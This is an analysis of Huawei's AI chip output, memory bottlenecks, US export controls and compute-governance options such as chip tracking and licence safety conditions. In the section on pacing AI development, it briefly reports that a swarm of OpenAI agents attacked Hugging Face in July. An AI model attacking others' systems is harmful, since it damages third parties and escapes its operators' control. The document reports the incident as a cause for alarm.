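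A lab short of chips can protect its models' benchmark scores for a time by giving customers less computing capacity, as DeepSeek may have done when it rationed access to its chatbot. The lab then loses revenue and users, but the shortage affects its models only later, when it has less money for the next training run.

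## When Chinese chips could replace American ones

If a Chinese lab loses its rented Nvidia chips, its only lasting alternative is chips made in China, where Huawei is the largest supplier. A lab may show in 2027 that these chips can train a frontier model. Making enough of them to do all the work Chinese companies now do on American chips is a much bigger task. It depends mostly on memory and looks unlikely before about 2030.

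### Where production gets stuck

Chip design is not the main obstacle, although designers have to work around what the factories can make. Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026 with slower, more plentiful memory. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both perform about 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's output.

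Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, joined two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei cut them to about 400 in the 950, probably because large dies fail more often. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so the share of dies that work drops exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. As an example, Epoch assumes that 70 percent of dies work for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of the 910C's dies and 35 percent of the 950's would work. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the 950's smaller dies.

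SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the dies, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine features in several passes on older machines. This is slower and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told The Straits Times that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

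Memory is currently the tightest limit. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has started producing HBM3, the generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times. Huawei has therefore relied largely on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

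| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | about 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

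The figures for each chip in the last column are calculated from its speed, and because of rounding they add up to slightly less than Epoch's total. The Wall Street Journal, in the Hindustan Times, also reports that Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, and says this is far below demand. Epoch's breakdown counts all 750,000 as 950PRs. Epoch expects only 320,000 of the 950DT, which Huawei offers for training.

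Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei's output provides less than 4 percent of that computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar figure in December 2025 using assumptions it considered very aggressive. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 4 percent to 2 percent, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

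Without foreign memory, and leaving out the 950PR, Huawei's position is much worse. Epoch splits the gap in computing power into two factors:

gap = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM)

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's memory makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is almost 200 times as large. Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, as CXMT expands and wastes less of its output. But Nvidia's newer chips will then get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. More memory will help Huawei a great deal, but by 2028 its weaker processors will account for almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

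The last step in making a chip is packaging, which joins the dies and memory stacks on a shared base. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025. China has large packaging companies, and Epoch considers packaging one of the country's relative strengths. Huawei needs these companies to do well because it has promised almost four times the speed by 2028, while SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and more money is lost when one part of a larger package fails.

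### Linking hundreds of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with optical cables between the racks. Any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same for 72 chips in a single rack. The comparison below multiplies Blablová and Rahman's per-chip specifications by the number of chips, using the B200's figures for Nvidia. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

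| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 289 petaflops | 162 petaflops | 1.8 |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second | 2.1 |
| Power for the chips alone | 269 kilowatts | 72 kilowatts | 3.7 |

Huawei's system is faster as a whole, but it takes about twice as much electricity and twice as much memory to do the same amount of arithmetic. The electricity is mainly an expense, since China has plenty of it. The memory is a more serious problem because a shortage of HBM limits how many processors Huawei can sell, and a system that makes up for weak processors uses more of it.

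The system costs about $8 million, or $21,000 per chip. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told The Straits Times that it can rival Nvidia's on some measures but is too expensive for smaller developers. Epoch puts the price of Nvidia's newer B300 at roughly $40,000 per chip, so the 72 chips in a rack would cost $2.9 million, excluding the rest of the rack.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can no longer offer full speed between every pair of chips. Data travels quickly between neighbouring chips, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbours. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

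In July 2026 Huawei publicly showed a SuperPoD with 1,024 accelerator cards, an eighth of the maximum number, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Huawei says these systems are in large-scale commercial use but hasn't given their size. The 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026 would fill 39 full-size SuperPoDs. Many of Huawei's latest chips are in a huge data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. The Wall Street Journal says it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

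Huawei's own figures for the benefit of large systems call for some caution. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) says that chips in conventional clusters spend over 40 percent of training time on communication. It also reports a simulation in which building a cluster of 100,000 chips from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips each multiplies the share of capacity that does useful work by 2.75. Eliminating a 40 percent loss would multiply that share by only 1.67, so the simulation must start from a considerably worse baseline or include other savings.

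### The Ascend roadmap to 2029

Huawei published its plans in September 2025, and Caixin Global (2025) reported the dates that month. Huawei revised the plans on 17 September 2026. The H100-equivalents in this table are based on 8-bit operations.

| Chip | Date given in 2025 | Date given in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Already in production | 0.5 | 1.6 |
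| 950DT | Late 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Late 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| 980 | Not announced | 2029 | 3.6 (preliminary) | 38.4 (preliminary) |

Nvidia's B200, which appeared in 2024, counts as 2.3 on the same scale, so Huawei expects to pass it in 2029. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* interprets the 960DT's earlier launch as a sign that Huawei is gaining confidence. The earlier launch also narrows the expected gap somewhat. Epoch expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, but Nvidia's coming VR200, which reaches 35 petaflops in training, would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT, which reaches 4.

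If the supply of HBM limits production, an earlier launch doesn't mean more computing power. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also uses twice as much memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 144. A given supply of HBM therefore yields the same total computing power whichever of the two chips Huawei makes.

Huawei also changed what the later chips are good at. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the original 970 at 4 petaflops on 8-bit numbers and 8 petaflops on 4-bit numbers. The revised figures are 3.6 and 14 petaflops. Short numbers are most useful for running finished models (inference), so the change suggests Huawei expects much of its business to come from inference.

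For the years after 2029, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, which stacks processor dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is using it first in phone chips and plans to bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Both dies in a stack have to work. On Epoch's assumptions, about half the stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about one in a hundred stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would, before counting failures during bonding. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a much denser process.

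### Running a model is easier than training one

A language model answers a question in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, so it can sell hundreds of thousands of chips without using any HBM. For decode, memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. At Epoch's assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

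Inference also tolerates chip failures. If one group of chips breaks down, a few users wait while the operator moves their requests elsewhere. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, and a failure in one can stop them all until the software restarts from the last saved copy. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a run on 20,000 chips of half the speed would have one about every 2.2 hours. A developer with slower chips needs more of them to match the same computing power, so its training runs would have more failures even if each chip were as reliable as Nvidia's.

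Software is another problem. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is much less mature, and developers have complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. In tests by DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, below the 76 percent expected from its specifications. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them adapt their programs. The 950 also supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make switching from CUDA easier.

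CANN could improve quickly if leading developers use it for their hardest jobs. Epoch thinks this has begun, but that CANN is still years behind. Some Chinese labs are also more willing than American ones to publish how their models work, which helps Huawei design for those models.

### DeepSeek's move from V4 to V5

Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia chips too, as the traces in its weights suggest, and adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend chips only after training.

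In June the Shenzhen city government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that this was full-parameter training, which adjusts all of the model's parameters rather than a small added set. A model that size fits only on many chips working together, so this was a real advance over using the chips for inference. But 1,000 of these chips have about as much computing power as 760 H100s, perhaps a tenth of what a final training run at the Chinese frontier now uses, and post-training starts from a model that already works. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

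In September, DeepSeek and Huawei added Ascend support to TileLang, a programming tool that also supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, and optimised it on a system of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). A developer that writes its programs in such a tool has less to rewrite when it changes chips, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia and also to return.

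Reports disagree on whether DeepSeek has begun training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a 3 November article in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, that describes a plan. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the core hardware and expects full training in 2027. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal's sources said DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. DeepSeek may have started with smaller trial runs, as developers normally do before a large one. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources.

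DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026, and DeepSeek isn't among China's largest companies, so many of the chips will probably have to come from later production.

Z.ai, like DeepSeek, has been working with Huawei to build systems around Ascend chips, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, whom Lin cites. If Alibaba succeeds in training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, Huawei won't be the only possible supplier, though T-Head competes with Huawei for the same Chinese memory. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others expand.

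### What a successful V5 would show

The Chinese company iFLYTEK reportedly trained a language model, Spark 3.5, on Chinese hardware in January 2024, though over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2024 used Western chips. A V5 trained on Ascend chips that came close to the best American models would be the first good evidence that these chips can sustain a long pre-training run at the frontier. It would also leave DeepSeek and Huawei with working software and solutions to technical problems, some of which other labs could reuse.

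The Wall Street Journal's sources spoke of a model trained mainly on Huawei's hardware. A developer could run early experiments or the most difficult stages on Nvidia chips and still describe V5 that way, so it matters whether an announcement says "mainly". Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the real benchmark will be how well models perform when developers train them fully on domestic chips. Even such a model might depend partly on foreign components, because many of Huawei's chips contain Korean memory.

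A good V5 would also be weak evidence about chip supply. A final training run the size of the one that probably produced Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 14,000 to 20,000 Ascend 950DTs if they were as efficient as Nvidia's chips. That is 4 to 6 percent of the 950DTs in Epoch's 2026 estimate. Beijing and Huawei could guarantee one favoured lab that many, but they couldn't do so for every lab and also supply the chips each needs for experiments and for serving its users.

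Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much extra labor and time V5 required. If it took three times as many engineers or twice as long as an equivalent run on Nvidia chips, a smaller lab without Huawei's staff on site might not be able to repeat it. A delay or a weak model would not necessarily mean the chips were at fault, since DeepSeek could have made poor choices about data or architecture. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long runs. Several models from different labs would be better evidence of that than V5 alone.

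### Why forecasts of 90 percent and 65 percent can both be right

According to the Economist, the bank UBS thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028. TrendForce expects them to reach that share of the high-end market in 2026. ServerNews reports that IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of Chinese computing power in 2027. These forecasts are not directly comparable because the first covers all AI processors, the second only the high-end market, and the third computing power.

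| Source and year | What it counts | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | AI chips shipped within China | 41% |
| TrendForce, 2026 | The high-end AI chip market in China | nearly 90% |
| UBS, 2028 | Supply of AI processors in China | nearly 90% |
| IFP, 2027 | All computing power that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad | about 35% |

IFP's total for 2027 is 8.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 65 percent, or about 5.7 million, would be American. But 2.8 million of the total is rented abroad and does not appear in Chinese sales figures. If all the rented compute is American, the chips inside China would come to 2.9 million American H100-equivalents and 3.1 million domestic ones, so domestic chips would provide about half the compute there.

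Most of the remaining difference arises because the market figures cover one year's sales, while IFP counts all the chips in use. Companies keep chips for several years, so Nvidia chips that Alibaba bought in 2023 are still in IFP's total but not in the 2026 market. IFP's total also includes smuggled chips, most of which market researchers presumably miss. Domestic makers could therefore win nearly every new legal order while American chips still provide half the computing power inside China.

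Chip counts can understate or overstate Chinese makers' share of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* gives IDC's count for 2025 as 1.65 million domestic chips and 2.2 million from Nvidia. An Ascend 910C has about five times the arithmetic speed of the H20, the main chip Nvidia could legally sell in China that year, so Chinese makers may have supplied a larger share of the computing power than of the chips. A count comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would overstate Huawei's share, because Blackwell chips are faster.

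The change in TrendForce's forecast also shows how much depends on policy. In December 2025 it expected domestic suppliers to take only about half of the high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By August it expected nearly 90 percent. The increase is probably due to the H200s not arriving, since Chinese factories can't have improved that much in eight months. UBS expects domestic suppliers to reach the same share two years later, possibly because it counts a wider range of processors, including weaker Nvidia cards.

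IFP made its forecast before the November rule. If the rule ended all renting and nothing else changed, American chips' share of China's computing power in 2027 would fall from 65 to 49 percent, and the total would shrink by about a third. The share from Chinese chips can therefore rise because China has lost access to American ones, as well as because it is making more of its own.

IFP's implied figure of 3.1 million domestic H100-equivalents may also be too high. China had about 700,000 at the end of 2025, and Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would bring that to 1.6 million. To reach 3.1 million, Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have to make another 1.5 million by the end of 2027. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about a million a year by 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. Smuggled HBM, chips with slower memory and the other Chinese makers would have to supply the rest.

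### What would bring replacement forward or push it back

The fastest improvement would come from CXMT raising the usable share of its HBM3 from one-fifth to two-fifths, which would give China twice as much from the same machines. CXMT should also increase the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch uses. Finished chips follow about five months after the wafers are started, so much of this expansion won't reach Huawei's output until 2029.

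IFP expects Chinese companies to be using American chips equivalent to 5.7 million H100s in 2027. If Huawei made a million H100-equivalents a year, it would need nearly six years to replace them. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At that rate, Huawei could replace the American chips in a few months, though Chinese companies will want far more chips by then. Huawei's 2030 output would still be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

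Huawei could also avoid the memory limit by selling more chips like the 950PR. Its published plans for later training chips don't show this, but the option would be more attractive if new model designs needed less memory traffic. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

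Tighter limits on chipmaking machines, as in the bill before Congress, would slow both SMIC and CXMT. Beijing could also delay the switch to Chinese chips by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong, which have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. Chinese labs would get their next models sooner, but fewer labs would spend 2027 finding faults in Huawei's software.

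## What chip controls can and cannot do for compute governance

Chinese chips are unlikely to replace American ones before about 2030, so for a few years American export law will still reach much of the computing power that Chinese developers use. How much this helps to govern AI depends on the aim. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways that compute can be used to govern AI. Visibility is the ability to track who develops advanced AI and how they use it. Allocation is influence over who builds which systems and when. Enforcement is making developers comply with rules.

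Export controls mainly affect who gets chips. They give officials some visibility as a by-product, but they do very little to enforce safety rules on developers.

### What officials learn from the rules

Large AI clusters draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, and regulators can count chips, unlike ideas. Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to use these properties, including reports from cloud companies, an international chip register and some monitoring of the work the chips do.

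The November 2026 rule provides some of this information. Exporters must report monthly on shipments to American-owned data centres in five countries, and sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are. BIS also learns from licence applications. When ByteDance and Alibaba asked to put 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia, it learned how much they wanted to expand there before any chips had shipped.

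Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. A chip receives only a long series of very basic instructions, which reveal little about the model it is helping to train. The data centre's operator knows more, because it bills customers for chip time and can see their network traffic. A cluster that answers users exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. But the rule requires information about the type of work mainly when a supplier claims the exemption for recommender systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further, requiring American developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

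BIS also learns nothing from its licences about chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. Estimates of China's total compute in 2026 already differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for a larger American programme. It would be easy to make a similar mistake about China's chips, especially once most of them come from Chinese factories.

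### Delay without safety conditions

Sastry and colleagues call export controls "negative redistribution", because they make it harder for particular countries to get compute. Slowing AI everywhere would require a different policy, and they consider a yearly cap on AI chip production and a "compute reserve". With a reserve, governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. If progress looked too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might hold back half of every order for another six months.

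Export controls do not slow frontier AI development as a whole. When chip production is fixed, a chip that doesn't go to Tencent goes to another customer, quite possibly an American lab. The controls then slow the developers who are behind and slightly help the leaders.

Chip controls delay Chinese developers by some months and make their work more expensive. This effect fades if BIS leaves its thresholds where they are, because developers learn to do more with each chip. A cluster just below the licence threshold of 758 H100s can perform about 10^25 operations in a year. If efficiency triples every year, as assumed earlier, then two years from now a year-long training run on the same cluster could achieve roughly what takes 9 × 10^25 operations today. BIS would have to lower the threshold repeatedly to keep catching the same capability, and each reduction would bring more harmless customers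 under the rule.

Compute is also a poor guide to the danger of some narrow systems. A specialised model for designing biological molecules, for example, may need far less compute than a general language model. Sastry and colleagues propose using large clusters, which governments can oversee, to build defences such as better cybersecurity against the misuse of small ones.

The lack of safety conditions is a bigger gap. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s in Johor can train any model it likes without testing it, and BIS has not said that a company with a licence for 70,000 would have to do more. The rule penalises whoever supplies chips without permission, and no part of it depends on whether the resulting model helps people write malware.

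Chip rules also can't control who uses a model after its developer has published the weights. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on two ordinary servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips amount to about 2 percent of the licence threshold. ChinaTalk points out that serving even a distilled or stolen model to many customers takes a lot of compute, and that the threshold is low enough to catch large deployments. The controls can therefore limit how many customers a Chinese company serves, but they can't stop a criminal group from running a single copy.

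### What the developers' choice implies

The same rule has a different effect on a developer that waits, one that rents or economises, and one that moves to domestic chips.

| What the developer does | How the controls act | What later easing does | Who fits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for restricted chips | As a pause in its largest runs | Releases the postponed runs, probably close together | No Chinese developer is known to |
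| Rents abroad or economises | As a delay and an added cost | Speeds up its next models | Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance; Tencent for training |
| Switches to domestic chips | Less and less, as it moves more work | Restores little, since it keeps its new software and suppliers | DeepSeek and Alibaba, if their plans hold; Tencent for inference |

Z.ai is between the last two rows because it economises on compute and is also building systems with Huawei. Most of the large companies also do several of these things at once, so the table describes kinds of work better than whole companies.

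If developers were waiting for the rules to ease, the danger would be greatest when that happened. A lab that had postponed a training run for a year would start it with better methods. If efficiency triples annually, it would get three times as much from the same chips as before. Labs would make up much of the delay within months, and several might reach a new level of capability together. A government that valued the controls as a pause would therefore need a plan for ending them. There is little sign that Chinese developers have a backlog of postponed training runs, though so few chips arrived during the H200 episode that it couldn't have revealed much of one.

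Washington has the most influence over developers that still rent U.S. chips. Moonshot wants Blackwell chips badly enough that it might accept conditions to keep using them. DeepSeek would have less reason to accept conditions once it can train its flagship model on Ascend chips. Washington could then affect its training mainly by limiting the machines and memory needed to make those chips.

Tighter rules push developers from renting Nvidia chips towards switching to Huawei's Ascends. The November rule therefore delays developers more now but leaves less influence over them later, although Huawei's limited output slows that loss. A lab that loses its Nvidia chips and can't get enough Ascends has less compute, even if it wants to switch. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on when AI becomes dangerous enough to need restraint. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028,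 which favours using the influence soon. Someone who expects them in the late 2030s should care more about which measures will still work after China has its own chips.

### How long the rules might last

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale writes that by regulating remote access, BIS appears to claim authority over a service as well, and over companies outside the United States that provide it. BIS had supported the stalled Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. It now has to argue that it already had much of the authority it asked for.

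BIS's legal position is probably strongest for new shipments. A chip on its way to Malaysia is plainly an export, and American export law has long restricted goods because of what the buyer will do with them. BIS's position is weaker for an operator that imported its chips lawfully in 2024 and now signs a contract with a Chinese tenant. Because nothing crosses a border, BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer. The 2018 export control act exempts BIS from most of the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, so a court might not consider the question until BIS tries to penalise somebody. The remote-access provisions in the pending defence bill could settle part of it sooner.

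It is also unclear how committed Commerce is to enforcing the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Commerce can soften the rule without changing its text. Because it hasn't published the factors it will weigh, two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same application. It can also leave applications undecided. ChinaTalk reports that licences have been taking much longer in recent years, and a tenant whose provider is still waiting in February 2027 will be in much the same position as one whose provider was refused.

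The rule also lets BIS use an "is informed" letter to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods and customers. This helps against a smuggler who has just set up a new firm. But BIS can withdraw these letters as easily as it sends them, and outsiders may never see them.

The US government made six large changes to chip export controls in the 22 months to November 2026, tightening them three times and loosening them three times. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, and its chips last several years. An operator in Johor has little reason to pay for inspections and customer records if it expects the next administration or summit to make them pointless.

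A statute would be more stable than the present rule, but mistakes in it could be harder to correct. If Congress wrote a fixed number of chips into law, the number would go out of date as chips and methods improved. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review which technologies they control. Congress could make the licensing requirement permanent and let BIS set the threshold, though Commerce would then keep much of the discretion that makes the present rule uncertain.

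### Measures that could outlast a chip shortage

Some of the rule's provisions would be useful even if China had all the chips it wanted. The best example is the requirement that data centre operators know their customers. If an AI system attacks a hospital's computers, investigators need to find out quickly who is running it and which data centre can switch it off. Sastry and colleagues compare this to shutting down the servers behind an illegal website whose owners are anonymous. This requires operators to know all their large customers, whatever their nationality. It also makes data centres in the United States, which the November rule leaves out, as important as those in Malaysia.

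Customer checks work only if the seller wants accurate answers. ChinaTalk cites a New York Times investigation into Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which had shipped more than $5 billion of American technology. BIS's presumption against data centres that refuse to answer helps with evasive buyers, but it helps less when the seller and the buyer both want an answer that lets the sale go through.

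**Location tracking.** The software that Nvidia plans to require of AI cloud companies abroad can report where its chips are. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds to come back,

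distance ≤ 100 × t kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Timing replies is less useful for telling apart nearby places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, where the difference would be a fraction of a millisecond, less than the delays that ordinary network equipment adds.

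Tracking is therefore good at showing that a chip has left Malaysia, but it can't show who is using one that has stayed. A Chinese developer renting chips in Johor would look the same as a local bank. Tracking also wouldn't work for older chips without the software or chips whose owners disconnect them, so someone would have to look for those in person. Sastry and colleagues suggest combining such methods with a register of every transfer and a physical fingerprint for each chip, based on tiny manufacturing differences. When they wrote, it was still unclear how to do this cheaply without damaging the chips.

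Beijing would object to tracking chips inside China. It already cited security concerns when it told companies to avoid the H20. Tracking would work better for chips rented abroad, because data centres in Malaysia or Thailand can accept it without Beijing's approval.

BIS could attach safety conditions to the licences it grants. For example, it might let Moonshot rent 20,000 H100s in Malaysia if Moonshot registered any training run above 10^25 operations, had an outside evaluator test the model for cyber and biological risks, and kept the weights private until the tests were finished. The data centre could end the rental if Moonshot broke these terms. This would turn a rule about who gets chips into one about how developers use them, and it would apply before training began, while the government could still withhold access to the chips.

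A lab would accept such terms only if it preferred them to doing without the chips. Many Chinese labs want to publish their weights, and few would let a rival government inspect their methods. Reports on training runs would also attract spies, a risk that Sastry and colleagues see in any collection of such data. An independent evaluator that told BIS only whether the model had passed would reduce both the inspection and spying problems. The conditions would still cover only runs on licensed chips, so a lab could do its riskiest work on Ascend chips.

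BIS has not proposed anything like this. American developers don't yet have equivalent legal duties, so it would be difficult to present the conditions to Chinese companies as a general safety standard. That could change if Congress adopted the kind of law that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

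Two governments that agreed to limit AI would each need to check that the other was complying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. The article argues that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement, and that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

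An inspector can learn more about how chips are being used than satellite images can show. With the operator's cooperation, network traffic can help to separate training from inference. Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that would keep tamper-resistant logs of their work, and proof-of-learning, a technique developers could use to show how much compute a training run had used. But both methods needed much more research in 2024, and neither could show whether a model had found a better way to train the next one. An agreement could probably start with the number and location of chips in large clusters, and add limits on training when the technology is ready.

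Such an agreement would have to include Chinese-made chips. It helps that only a few factories can make them and that a hidden factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely difficult to build. But Beijing would have to open the factories' records, and it has no reason to do so as long as Washington uses information about Chinese chipmaking to decide what to ban next.

### Does a lead make slowing down possible?

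Supporters of controls often say a lead over China would let American developers be more careful. Amodei (2026) makes this argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks AI has been improving drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because models increasingly help to build their successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

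The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he combines these steps with limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, so that China can't overtake the United States in the meantime. He writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China.

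Some arithmetic shows how tight that limit is. Let L be the lead in months. Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction p of their normal speed while the followers continue at a fraction q of theirs, with q greater than p. The lead is used up after

L / (q − p) months

By then the leaders have reached each new level of capability up to (1 − p) × L / (q − p) months later than they otherwise would have, and this delay is the time gained for safety work.

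| Lead at the start | Leaders' speed | Followers' speed | The lead lasts | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Stopped | Full | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | Half | Full | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.5 months | Half | Three-quarters | 26 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | Half | Full | 24 months | 12 months |

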